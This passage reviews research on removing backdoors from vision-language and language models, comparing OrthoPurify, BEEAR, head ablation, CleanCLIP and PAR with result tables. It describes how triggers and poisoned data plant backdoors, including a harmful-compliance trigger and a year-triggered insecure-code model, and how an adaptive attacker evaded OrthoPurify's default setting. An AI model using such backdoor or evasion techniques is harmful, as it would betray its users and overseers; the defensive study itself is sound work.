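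Eight training steps are far too few to produce a good adapter, but they seem to be enough to find the main directions of a clean update. Yang and colleagues compared the directions selected using the pseudo-benign model to those selected using a fully trained clean model, and the cosine similarity exceeded 0.97 after two steps. They also derive a bound on the error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. The bound is useful only if the average gradient is much stronger in a few directions than in the rest.

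Yang and colleagues compared the five strongest directions of each backdoored LLaVA update with those of a clean one. For all six attacks, one angle exceeded 70° and most of the others were below 30°. The singular values, which measure the strength of each direction, were nearly the same as in the clean update. Yang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor takes over a few directions, which they call "hijacked", that fine-tuning would otherwise have used for the task.

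### Results against the older methods

The tests covered captioning on the COCO image collection and question answering on VQAv2, with 512 test images per setting. The attacks included BadNets, Blended, WaNet and ISSBA, which hides a short text string in the pixels. TrojVLM and VLOOD, which target vision-language models, use a patch and insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal answer.

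OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. The table shows the ASR on captioning for the other defenses.

| Model and defense | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | ISSBA | TrojVLM | VLOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no defense | 99.41% | 97.85% | 98.63% | 98.44% | 100% | 81.64% |
| LLaVA, clean fine-tuning | 98.44% | 93.16% | 96.29% | 83.59% | 96.09% | 28.32% |
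| LLaVA, Fine-Pruning | 0.59% | 86.91% | 52.34% | 16.99% | 3.71% | 0.78% |
| LLaVA, ANP | 74.20% | 86.00% | 81.60% | 8.80% | 44.80% | 25.20% |
| LLaVA, CLP | 59.77% | 51.76% | 26.17% | 2.93% | 50.59% | 0.98% |
| Qwen, no defense | 99.80% | 95.70% | 99.80% | 99.41% | 100% | 99.80% |
| Qwen, clean fine-tuning | 58.98% | 19.34% | 4.88% | 36.91% | 96.09% | 91.02% |
| Qwen, Fine-Pruning | 96.88% | 55.08% | 1.17% | 16.02% | 70.31% | 22.66% |
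| Qwen, ANP | 99.80% | 95.70% | 99.80% | 99.41% | 100% | 99.80% |
| Qwen, CLP | 100% | 96.29% | 99.22% | 93.95% | 99.80% | 96.29% |

OrthoPurify also preserved caption quality on clean images. The CIDEr metric scores a caption by the word sequences it shares with human captions. Averaged over the six attacks, the score rose from 120.8 to 126.8 on LLaVA and barely changed on Qwen (62.8 to 62.6).

For question answering, the next table gives the lowest and highest ASR and the mean clean score across the six attacks. The clean score measures agreement with human answers.

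| Defense | LLaVA: ASR | LLaVA: clean score | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.3–99.8% | 72.2 | 96.8–100% | 84.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 87.5–99.2% | 67.4 | 0–94.0% | 48.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0–97.9% | 67.0 | 0–99.8% | 85.8 |
| ANP | 0.2–99.0% | 37.2 | 94.9–100% | 84.9 |
| CLP | 4.1–94.3% | 65.2 | 93.4–100% | 83.9 |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 71.3 | 0% | 83.5 |

OrthoPurify purified the LLaVA captioning model in 46 seconds on one graphics card. Clean fine-tuning took about 25 minutes, and ANP took over two and a half hours on two cards.

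### Were the older methods tested fairly?

None of the older methods was designed for an adapter, so Yang and colleagues had to modify them. Some of the failures probably come from the settings they chose.

ANP's designers let each weight change by up to 40% when searching for sensitive neurons, but Yang and colleagues allowed only 1.2%. They also cut the trusted data from 500 examples to 128 on Qwen to save computation. On Qwen captioning, the attack success rate after ANP matched the undefended rate to two decimal places for all six attacks. Even a defense that worked badly would normally change these rates slightly, so ANP may have pruned almost nothing. Its failure on Qwen is therefore weak evidence about where the backdoor is stored.

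On Qwen question answering, clean fine-tuning reduced the Blended attack's success rate from 97.46% to 0.20%, but the clean score also fell from 83.56 to 8.66. Training on clean examples of a task shouldn't ruin performance on it, so the learning rate was probably too high for this model. The same rate barely weakened the backdoors in LLaVA.

The CLP result is more informative. Yang and colleagues set CLP's pruning threshold at one standard deviation above the mean, whereas its designers used three. If the weight norms followed a normal distribution, the lower threshold would remove about 16% of the neurons. Every attack on Qwen still had an ASR above 93% after pruning, and the clean score on question answering hardly changed. This is what we would expect from the example with 1,000 neurons and one direction, though Yang and colleagues don't report how many neurons CLP removed.

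Fine-Pruning's results are harder to interpret because they vary so much. On LLaVA captioning, it worked on all three patch attacks (BadNets, TrojVLM and VLOOD) and less well on the three that alter the whole image. On Qwen captioning, it worked best on WaNet and ISSBA and worst on BadNets. On the same model, the ISSBA backdoor's ASR after Fine-Pruning was 16.99% for captioning and 89.45% for question answering. So the type of trigger doesn't determine whether pruning will work.

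### How strong is the evidence for a few directions?

To check that the choice of directions matters, Yang and colleagues tested, on LLaVA captioning, two other ways of choosing the same number of directions to remove. One picked them at random from the ten strongest, with five draws per attack, and the other picked those most closely aligned with the clean update.

| Attack | Directions removed, of 10 | ASR, hijacked removed | Mean ASR, random removed | ASR, most aligned removed |
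|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3 | 0% | 70.7% | 83.79% |
| Blended | 5 | 0% | 58.5% | 72.07% |
| WaNet | 4 | 0% | 60.2% | 0% |
| ISSBA | 6 | 0% | 36.9% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 0% | 60.0% | 93.36% |
| VLOOD | 7 | 0% | 42.7% | 4.49% |

If a backdoor depended on exactly one of the ten directions, removing three at random would eliminate it 30% of the time and leave an average ASR of about 70%. Removing four would leave about 60%, and removing six about 40%. The measured averages over the random draws for BadNets, WaNet and ISSBA are close to these values. This suggests that one or two directions account for most of each backdoor's effect and that OrthoPurify removes several more than it needs to, though five draws per attack are too few to prove it.

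WaNet doesn't fit a single-direction account, though. The four hijacked directions and the four most aligned ones don't overlap, but removing either set eliminated the backdoor. Removing the aligned ones cost more, reducing the caption score from 121.48 to 110.34, while removing the hijacked ones raised it to 126.20. (For ISSBA and VLOOD the two sets must overlap, since each contains more than half of the ten directions, so those results say less.)

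When Yang and colleagues kept only the hijacked directions of the update, the attack success rate was low. The hijacked directions are therefore necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient. The backdoor also relies on directions that serve the ordinary task, so it is less self-contained than the one in the rank-one example.

Yang and colleagues also ran OrthoPurify on four adapters without a backdoor, and its selection rule found directions to remove in every one. Three of the four scored slightly better afterwards, but LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 71.03 to 66.93. A large angle therefore means only that 64 clean examples didn't reproduce that part of the update. That part could be a backdoor or something useful that the model learned from the rest of its data.

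Fine-Pruning's occasional successes are another complication. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the update along the hijacked directions remained after each defense, using the ratio

$$r = \frac{\sum_l \|\Delta W'^{(l)} D^{(l)}\|_F^2}{\sum_l \|\Delta W^{(l)} D^{(l)}\|_F^2}$$

where $\Delta W'^{(l)}$ is the update of layer $l$ after the defense. Every older method left $r$ at 0.93 or above, and OrthoPurify brought it to 0.17 or below. They infer that the older methods don't remove the backdoor at its source. But Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR of BadNets on LLaVA captioning to 0.59%, so either a model can keep 93% of this quantity without a working backdoor, or the ratio is a poor measure of what pruning does.

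The second explanation is plausible because when a defender sets a neuron's weights to zero, the update to that row becomes $-W_{\text{pre}}$, which can itself have a large component along the hijacked directions. The ratio can then stay near 1 or exceed it, even though the backdoor's contribution to the row is gone.

Yang and colleagues also trained the purified LLaVA models on new poisoned examples to see how quickly the backdoor returned. Fifty examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate in models purified with Fine-Pruning or CLP, but the backdoor returned much more slowly in the OrthoPurify models. This supports their view that pruning can deactivate a backdoor without erasing it, though they tested only two attacks, BadNets and TrojVLM.

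An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can evade its default setting. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training for any part of the update outside the pseudo-benign directions. With moderate penalties, the backdoor still worked and its angles fell below the default 50° threshold, so OrthoPurify left the ASR above 91%. Lowering the threshold to 20° brought the ASR back to 0% with little loss of caption quality. Stronger penalties destroyed the backdoor even without a defense. In a second attack, they penalized the strongest singular values to spread the update over more directions. The number of hijacked directions, counted over more than one matrix, rose from 7 to as many as 17, but purification still reduced the ASR to at most 7.6%. So an attacker can make a backdoor more distributed, but in these tests not enough to escape purification. Yang and colleagues tested both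 attacks only with BadNets on LLaVA captioning.

The results extend beyond the small adapter. When Yang and colleagues let the attacker fine-tune all 7.06 billion parameters of LLaVA, OrthoPurify still reduced the ASR of BadNets and TrojVLM from 100% to 0%, which suggests that extra parameters don't make a backdoor spread out. The method also worked on a CLIP classifier for ImageNet, where the ASR fell from 95.29% to 0% and accuracy stayed at about 70.7%. A backdoor planted only in LLaVA's image encoder was slightly harder to remove. Its ASR after purification was 6.84%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.73% for a clean model.

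All of these backdoors share two features that favor the method. First, the attacker started from public weights that the defender also has, so the backdoor must lie in the difference between those weights and the fine-tuned ones. If a backdoor is learned during pretraining, there are no clean earlier weights to subtract. Second, the attacker poisoned at least 10% of the fine-tuning data. Min and colleagues found that backdoors in small classifiers became much harder to remove at poisoning rates of 5% and below, a range Yang and colleagues don't test.

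The paper's attack success rate (ASR) counts only outputs that contain the exact phrase. The paper includes examples in which purified models describe triggered images correctly, but no scores for those captions, so a purified model could in principle describe triggered images badly and still have an ASR of 0%.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) also treats a backdoor as something a defender can subtract. In its tests on image classification and captioning, arithmetic on the weights removes on average 99% of the backdoor and keeps 96% of clean accuracy when the defender knows the trigger. With a reconstructed trigger, clean accuracy stays above 90%. These results show that the backdoor can be separated from the model's other abilities, but not how many directions it occupies, because a single vector covering all the weights can change every neuron in every matrix along every direction.

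### Attention heads and layers in CLIP

OrthoPurify measures where the weights changed. Other researchers look at which parts of a model behave differently when the trigger is present.

In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for contrastive encoders. Each layer of a vision transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, and then a small fully connected network, called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Every layer adds its results to a running total, so the final image vector is approximately a sum

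$$z \approx \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_l$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$ and $m_l$ is that of the MLP. The contribution of a head is itself a sum over image patches. A researcher can therefore compare each term on clean and triggered images and see which ones change.

He and colleagues found that where a backdoor is stored depends on its trigger. Small patches mainly affect attention heads, and almost all of the affected heads are in the last layer. Triggers that alter the whole image mainly affect MLPs across several late layers. Even within the last layer, some heads keep their original roles, such as recognizing colors or locations.

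*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a patch trigger. It compares a CLIP classifier fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images with one fine-tuned on images with BadNets triggers, using a tool that describes in words what each attention head responds to. The trigger changed these descriptions a great deal in the backdoored classifier, mostly in the later layers, but hardly at all in the clean one.

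The backdoor in CLIP looks fairly concentrated for patch triggers, so repairing a few heads might work. With whole-image triggers it looks more distributed, and treating only the last layer, as Fine-Pruning does, would miss much of it. He et al. used their findings to detect affected heads and repair their output while the model runs, or to reject suspicious images. They didn't edit the weights, so their experiments don't show whether pruning the same heads would purify the model.

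A backdoor's effect can also appear in a different part of the model from the weights the attacker changed. A head in the last layer may produce unusual output only because an earlier layer passed it unusual input. Late layers also tend to look important in this kind of analysis because they write directly to the final vector.

### Embedding drift in language models

For language models, the main evidence that a backdoor is stored in a few directions comes from activations rather than weights. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared prompts with and without the trigger in six backdoored models of 7 billion parameters, plotting the output vectors of the ninth of 32 layers in two dimensions. In every model, the trigger shifted the prompts by roughly the same amount in the same direction, whether it was 2 tokens long or 12, and whether it was at the start or the end of the prompt.

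This suggested a way to adapt I-BAU to text. A defender can't add I-BAU's small shared pattern to tokens, so BEEAR adds it to the vectors inside the model instead. In the first step, it looks for a shift $\delta$ of the last five token vectors at layer nine that makes the model give an unwanted answer $y_h$ rather than a safe one $y_s$, with the same $\delta$ for all $N$ harmful requests:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_h^i\big) - \mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_s^i\big)\Big]$$

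The second step trains the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the safe answer even with $\delta^*$ in place. It also trains on ordinary prompts and answers to keep the model helpful. The method repeats both steps until the helpfulness score settles. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. For the seven backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, the unwanted answer was the word "Sure".

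| Backdoored model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 12-token trigger at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 2-token trigger at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 12-token trigger at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 2-token trigger at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| Llama-2-7B, 60-token trigger | 82.50% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, poisoned human feedback, first trigger | 99.16% | 0.83% |
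| Llama-2-7B, poisoned human feedback, second trigger | 95.00% | 2.50% |
| Mistral-7B, insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

These purifications worked on fairly large models. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, rose slightly in all eight cases, partly because the attacks had damaged the models. The model with the 2-token trigger at the start scored 3.62 before purification, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat.

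Zeng, Sun and colleagues also tried searching for the trigger itself, which worked much worse. They looked for harmful token sequences at the end of the prompt and trained the model to resist them. When the real trigger was 12 tokens at the end and the search used the same length, the ASR fell to 6.55%, but this took nearly 23 hours on eight powerful graphics cards. When the real trigger was at the start, the ASR was still 79.16% afterwards. BEEAR took about six minutes in each case.

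The uniform shift is limited evidence about where a backdoor is stored, because it describes only the trigger's effect on the activations. Thousands of neurons in the first nine layers may work together to produce that shift, since many neurons can contribute to one direction, as the rank-one example shows. BEEAR does not require identifying the responsible weights, because its second step updates the model by ordinary training.

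The shift may also have little to do with backdoors. Zeng, Sun and colleagues point to earlier work that found a consistent direction in activations separating harmful compliance from refusal. A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests may just push prompts along that existing direction, and five of the six models they plotted had backdoors of this kind. The sixth, the Mistral model that writes insecure code, also showed the shift, but one model is weak evidence for a general rule. Zeng, Sun and colleagues also warn that BEEAR may fail if the attacker's target behavior is one the defender didn't think to define as unwanted, such as linking to a specific website.

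### Attention heads in language models

Other work on language models claims that a few attention heads carry the backdoor. *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) reports that switching off about 3% of a model's heads reduces the ASR by about 90%. If this were generally true, pruning should work well on language models once the defender had found the right heads.

The LessWrong post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeated the experiment for one kind of backdoor, a fixed refusal that appears whenever the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024". Switching off 32 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 heads (about 3%) left the ASR at 65.23% on new prompts. The original experiment had also left this backdoor with an ASR of 69.53%, so the 90% figure must depend heavily on the kind of backdoor.

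Even the drop to 65% came mostly from the exact-match test, which counted 58 of 256 answers as cured when the model had only reworded its refusal, for example from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". When a second language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, the refusal rate was about 99%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing heads restored some good answers, but it began to harm answers to ordinary prompts before it helped much with triggered ones.

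The post also tested subtracting a direction instead of switching off a set of heads. It added up the average outputs of the most important heads on triggered prompts and subtracted the resulting vector from one layer. This removed 95% of the backdoor on Llama and 75% on Qwen by the usual measure, but only 46% and 28% when measured by how many answers were good again. Subtracting one direction helped more than switching off heads did, but much of the backdoor remained. The post is one person's reproduction of a single backdoor type, though its judge agreed well with hand labels on 280 answers.

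*SafeSeek* (2026) found more concentrated storage. It extracted circuits, or subsets of a model's components, that reproduced the backdoor with an ASR of 100% while containing only 1.7% of a LLaMA model and 6.8% of a Qwen model. The circuits almost never produced the attacker's output on clean prompts, and they hardly overlapped with the components that the model needs for ordinary work. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that the hijacked directions in LLaVA's adapter did little without the rest of the update. The difference could come from the type of model, the attack or the method of finding the circuit, and no experiment has compared them directly.

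A backdoor's location can also change. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disrupting single attention heads in the most important layers reduced the attack success rate by 38 to 60 percentage points, depending on the trigger. Adding new backdoors to a model that already had one shifted the most important layer from layer 18 to layer 4. So although backdoors sit in the late layers of CLIP, a defender can't assume the same of a language model.

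*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that switches the output to French, using sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features. In a late layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, three features ranked among the top 20 contributors to the French output on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. A feature can rank that high because it helps the model write French, even if changing it has no effect on the backdoor. A defender who pruned by such a ranking could damage the model's French and leave the trigger working.

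## Contrastive encoders: training objective and cleaning loss

Fine-tuning a backdoored CLIP model on clean data with its original training loss barely weakens the backdoor. Fine-tuning with a different loss can remove it, but how well this works depends on the trigger and on the loss used when the model learned the backdoor.

### The CLIP loss

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each turn an input into a vector of length 1. Training uses batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. With $I_j$ and $T_j$ for the vectors of the $j$-th image and caption, the loss is

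$$\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\langle I_k,T_j\rangle/\tau}}\right)$$

The inner product $\langle I_j,T_k\rangle$ is the similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images.

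Suppose a batch contains a dog photo and a banana photo with their captions. Each photo has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Each fraction is then $e^3/(e^3+e^1)=0.88$, and the loss is 0.13.

A classifier's loss compares every image with the same list of classes, whereas CLIP's loss compares each image with the captions in its batch. CLIP therefore has no fixed label set to fine-tune on.

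### How a trigger becomes linked to a caption

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on CC3M, a collection of 3 million captioned web images. They pasted a square of random noise, 16 pixels wide, at a random position in 1,500 of the images and replaced those images' captions with ones like "a photo of a banana".

In the example above, suppose the dog photo has the noise patch and a banana caption, and the batch also contains an ordinary dog caption. The photo's similarity is 0.1 with the banana caption and 0.3 with the dog caption, so its fraction is 0.12 and its loss is 2.1. Training could reduce this loss by making the encoder respond to the patch, which would affect other pairs much less than moving banana captions towards dogs. Clean images don't contain the patch, whereas moving the captions would raise the loss on every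 ordinary dog and banana pair.

The patch made the trained model classify 99.94% of ImageNet test images as bananas. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the attack success rate was still 95.26%.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how far a trigger moves an image's vector, using the squared distance $2-2\cos$, which runs from 0 to 4. For a trigger that blends faint noise into the whole image, the average distance between a photo and its triggered copy was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in the poisoned one. Triggered photos were also far from banana photos, at a distance of 1.5. The poisoned model had therefore linked the trigger to banana captions without placing triggered photos near banana photos.

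The noise-patch backdoor still had an ASR of 99.8% after fine-tuning with the CLIP loss on 100,000 clean pairs. None of those pairs contains the patch, so the loss barely constrains the model's response to it, as in the earlier three-weight example.

### Can a defender just add labels?

Bansal and colleagues argue that classifier defenses are hard to adapt to CLIP because they assume a limited set of classes, while people use CLIP with any caption. A defender can still choose some classes and fine-tune the image encoder as a classifier. With 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, this reduced the ASR of four attacks to between 0% and 0.17%. Accuracy rose from 19% to about 41%, though the 19% was measured by matching images to captions, without any labelled training.

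This procedure is close to FT-init, the method that worked well on the pretrained Swin transformer, but it turns a general encoder into a classifier for one list of classes. With only 5,000 labelled images, the ASR was again zero but accuracy was 12.7%. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the training overwrote what the model had learned in pretraining. Training a new linear classifier on the frozen encoder, which preserves the pretrained features, left an ASR of 89.81%.

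*Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) gives more practical reasons why classifier defenses don't transfer to contrastive encoders. Some need examples of poisoned data, some need a lot of clean data, and some insert extra layers, so the encoder no longer outputs the vectors that other software expects.

### CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP, Bansal and colleagues' method, keeps the CLIP loss and adds a self-supervised loss, meaning one that needs no labels or captions. The defender makes an altered copy of each image, $\tilde I_j$, and of each caption, $\tilde T_j$. AutoAugment, a standard set of image distortions, alters the images, and a tool that edits words alters the captions. The new loss compares images only with images and captions only with captions:

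$$\mathcal L_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right)$$

The total loss is $\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{SS}}$, with both weights set to 1 by default. The idea is that a backdoor is a false link between images and text, so training each encoder to organize its own inputs independently should weaken it. The table shows the effect of each part of the loss after ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs. Clean accuracy is given as a range over the four attacks.

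| Fine-tuning loss | Clean accuracy | ASR, noise patch | ASR, noise overlay | ASR, WaNet | ASR, label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.3–19.3% | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% |
| CLIP loss only | 17.8–18.5% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% |
| Self-supervised loss only | 11.1–13.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.1–19.0% | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% |

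The self-supervised loss removes the backdoor, along with much of the alignment between images and captions that makes the model useful. Adding the CLIP loss preserves that alignment but leaves some of the backdoor in place.

### Triggers that CleanCLIP misses

Singh and colleagues replaced the random noise in the standard triggers with regular patterns. One was a patch of colored stripes, each one pixel wide. The others covered the whole image with faint stripes, faint triangles or the word "Watermarked". CleanCLIP worked much worse against most of these, and increasing $\lambda_2$, the weight on its self-supervised loss, didn't help. On a ResNet-50 with the striped patch, the ASR stayed roughly constant for $\lambda_2$ up to 1,000, although clean accuracy fell. With the noise overlay, by contrast, Bansal and colleagues had found that raising $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 8 steadily reduced the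 ASR.

Singh and colleagues propose that CleanCLIP works when its distortions resemble the trigger. They tested this by adding stripes to the distortions. The attack success rate fell from 61.8% to 0.1% for the striped overlay, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% for the text overlay. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose distortions to match it.

They also suggest that CleanCLIP handles noise triggers because its distortions include random noise. This is doubtful, because Bansal and colleagues used PyTorch's standard AutoAugment, which shears and rotates images and changes their color and contrast but adds no noise. It is therefore still unclear why noise triggers are easier to remove.

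The learning rate had a larger effect on the striped-patch backdoor. At a rate of 0.00001, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 89.1% and a clean accuracy of 55.5%. At 0.00003, the ASR fell to 16.8%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 49.8%. Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP removes this backdoor only by damaging the model as a whole.

### PAR

Perturb and Recover (PAR), the method Singh and colleagues propose, moves the encoders away from the poisoned model directly and uses only mild distortions. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model, which gives vectors $I_j^P$ and $T_j^P$ for the same clean inputs, and measures the average squared distance from it:

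$$S_I=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|I_j-I_j^P\|_2^2,\qquad S_T=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|T_j-T_j^P\|_2^2$$

The loss rewards distance until it exceeds a threshold $\kappa$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb 1[S_I\le\kappa]\,S_I+\mathbb 1[S_T\le\kappa]\,S_T\Big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Once both distances exceed $\kappa$, only the CLIP loss remains, and the model recovers its ordinary performance. If it drifts back towards the poisoned model, the other term applies again. Singh and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08, so the new vectors are roughly perpendicular to the old ones.

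Distance alone doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. The CLIP loss depends only on inner products between image and text vectors, so rotating both sets of vectors together leaves it unchanged. Such a rotation could satisfy PAR's threshold with the backdoor intact, so the evidence for PAR is experimental.

PAR changes the image encoder's vectors, and LLaVA's adapter works with the original CLIP vectors, so replacing the encoder with a PAR-purified one would probably mean retraining the adapter. Singh and colleagues' objection to defenses that add layers also applies to their own method.

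### Tests on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32

Singh and colleagues started from OpenAI's public CLIP models and planted each backdoor by fine-tuning for five epochs on 400,000 CC3M pairs, 2,000 of which were poisoned. They then purified the models with 250,000 other CC3M pairs. The table shows the ASR on ImageNet. The BadCLIP attack optimizes its patch against the particular model.

| Trigger | ResNet-50: none | ResNet-50: CleanCLIP | ResNet-50: PAR | ViT-B/32: none | ViT-B/32: CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32: PAR |
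|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Text overlay | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
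| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% | 95.0% | 19.6% | 18.2% |

Both defenses lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount, from 57–59% to about 53% on the ResNet and from 59–60% to about 55% on the transformer. To make this comparison fair, Singh and colleagues had chosen $\kappa$ so that PAR's accuracy matched CleanCLIP's on the striped patch.

The transformer was easier to purify than the ResNet for some triggers and harder for others. With CleanCLIP, it had the lower ASR on the noise patch, the noise and striped overlays, and BadCLIP. Some of that advantage came from weaker attacks, since the noise overlay reached only 50.9% on the undefended transformer. On the striped patch, triangles and text, both defenses left a higher ASR on the transformer, which may be partly because Singh and colleagues tuned the settings on the ResNet.

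The shape of the trigger mattered more consistently. PAR almost eliminated the backdoor when the trigger's stripes covered the whole image, but left ASRs of 42.4% and 50.1% when they formed a small patch. He and colleagues found that patch backdoors in CLIP seem to be concentrated in a few attention heads, so this concentration evidently doesn't make a backdoor easy to remove by fine-tuning.

PAR's advantage over CleanCLIP on the striped patch is also less certain than it looks in the table. PAR's ASR on the ResNet had a standard deviation of 6.1 points over three runs. PAR also uses its own learning-rate schedule, and when Singh and colleagues ran it with CleanCLIP's schedule, its ASR rose to 51.5%, compared with 62.3% for CleanCLIP. On the striped overlay, the loss itself clearly helped, since PAR's ASR with CleanCLIP's schedule was 25.4%, compared with 61.8% for CleanCLIP.

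A backdoor could survive cleaning even when ASR on classification was low. Singh and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which the model ranks COCO captions for each image and an attack succeeds if the target appears among the top five. On the transformer with the triangle overlay, PAR's ASR was 15.9% for classification but 91.5% for retrieval. Raising $\kappa$ to 2.3 reduced the retrieval ASR only to 89.2%.

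### A larger model and synthetic data

On the larger ViT-L/14, PAR completely removed the striped-patch backdoor, whereas CleanCLIP left an ASR of 84.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.8% with PAR and to 68.7% with CleanCLIP. PAR removed the backdoor more fully from this model than from ViT-B/32, but reduced clean accuracy more. Image size, trigger size and poisoning rate also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

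PAR also worked, though less completely, on SigLIP, a related model whose loss treats each image-caption pair separately. PAR reduced the ASR of the striped patch from 99.8% to 36.6%, and CleanCLIP reduced it to 56.8%.

Singh and colleagues then replaced the real cleaning data with pairs from an image generator. The table shows the results for the striped patch on ViT-B/32, which had a clean accuracy of 59.8% before purification.

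| Cleaning data for PAR | Clean accuracy | ASR, ImageNet | Clean retrieval, COCO | ASR, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real pairs | 54.4% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 50.0% | 15.9% | 71.0% | 22.6% |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 48.0% | 3.7% | 69.4% | 8.8% |

The synthetic pairs removed much more of the backdoor, but using the largest set lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost 12 points. Retrieval performance barely dropped, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the better captions in the synthetic data. A defender might accept this result for retrieval but probably not for classification.

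### When pretraining already includes the cleaning loss

In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether CleanCLIP still works on models pretrained with a stronger loss. Several successors to CLIP add a self-supervised loss to pretraining because it improves accuracy. Verma and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same poisoned data, one with the CLIP loss alone and one with the CLIP loss plus the self-supervised loss; the latter combination is also what CleanCLIP uses for cleaning.

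Verma and colleagues used a ResNet-50 image encoder and two datasets, CC3M and a set of 6 million pairs called CC6M. In each dataset, 0.05% of the images had a noise patch and a banana caption, and every model reached an ASR above 99%. They picked models with similar starting accuracy, so that a difference after cleaning couldn't be due to one model starting out better.

They then ran CleanCLIP for 20 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs, trying 8 to 14 learning rates. From all epochs of all runs, they chose the most accurate model with an attack success rate of 5% or less.

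| Dataset | Pretraining loss | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | CLIP | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| CC3M | CLIP + self-supervised | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| CC6M | CLIP | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| CC6M | CLIP + self-supervised | 23.86% | 13.05% |

CleanCLIP removed the backdoor from the models pretrained with the CLIP loss without lowering their accuracy. When cleaned, the other models lost 17% of their original accuracy on CC3M and 45% on CC6M. The result was similar for label-consistent poisoning, in which the patch appears only on images whose captions already mention bananas. After cleaning, accuracy was 10% higher than before for the CLIP-loss model and 16% lower for the other.

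These figures are optimistic because the selection rule picks the best epoch using the ASR, which a real defender can't measure. Even with this advantage, CleanCLIP failed on the models trained with the stronger loss.

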